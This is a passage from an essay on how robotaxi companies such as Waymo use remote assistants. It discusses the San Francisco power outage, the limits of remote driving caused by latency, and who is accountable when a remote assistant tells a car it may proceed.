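Hiring more assistants would have helped only up to a point, because a company can't keep enough of them on duty for a rare power cut. Answering the same question once for all cars is more effective. Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole region as having no power. A Waymo manager told a city hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to ask about each signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

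This removes the queue, but also a check. Police officers were directing traffic at some of the dark intersections that day, and a car that treats every one as a four-way stop could ignore their signals. Cars should therefore still be able to ask about anything unusual, and those questions should go ahead of routine ones. Waymo told the hearing that it has created a system for prioritizing problems, but it wouldn't say when it would have more capacity to respond.

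Companies that run many software agents could face the same situation. If a login service fails, hundreds of agents may ask for help within a minute. One person can answer them all if the harness groups identical questions, but not if each agent opens its own window. Agents that get no answer also need a fallback. They can usually just wait, whereas a car has to find somewhere out of the way first.

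### Who is responsible for advice

Koopman (2026) rejects the distinction between advising a car and driving it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the industry is putting off the question of accountability. He thinks the important question is whether the car and its assistant are safe together. After the San Francisco power cut, Missy Cummings, who researches automation at George Mason University, called for regulation of how companies use remote staff (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

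The Austin case shows why the distinction is awkward, since Waymo can say that the car decided to pass the bus, while the car's designers can say that it relied on a person. This may matter little to someone injured in a crash, because the company answers for both the car and its staff. It matters more for deciding who needs a licence, what training the law should require, and whether to correct the software or the staff's instructions.

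The industry replies that driving the cars remotely would be worse than advising them. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in the 250 milliseconds its camera image takes to reach the Philippines, and another 3.5 metres while the command comes back, not counting the person's reaction time. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay as short as 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no comparable threshold exists for remote advice.

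Remote driving also adds a second controller. If the remote driver steers left because the lane looked free on her screen, but a cyclist has since entered it, the car must either follow an outdated command or overrule the person who is supposed to be driving. If the connection drops mid-turn, the software has to take over without warning. These problems shrink at walking pace, because the car moves only about 0.7 metres during the same half-second round trip. Tesla's speed cap makes sense for that reason.

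This is a good argument against steering a moving car from an office, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a remote assistant's answer. An assistant who tells a waiting car that it may go is one of its controllers for that moment, because she has caused it to act. Companies and regulators should treat such answers as control actions and investigate wrong ones as they would a driver's mistakes. Waymo says it logs and audits every interaction, so it could publish how often its assistants give permission to proceed and how often they are wrong to do so.
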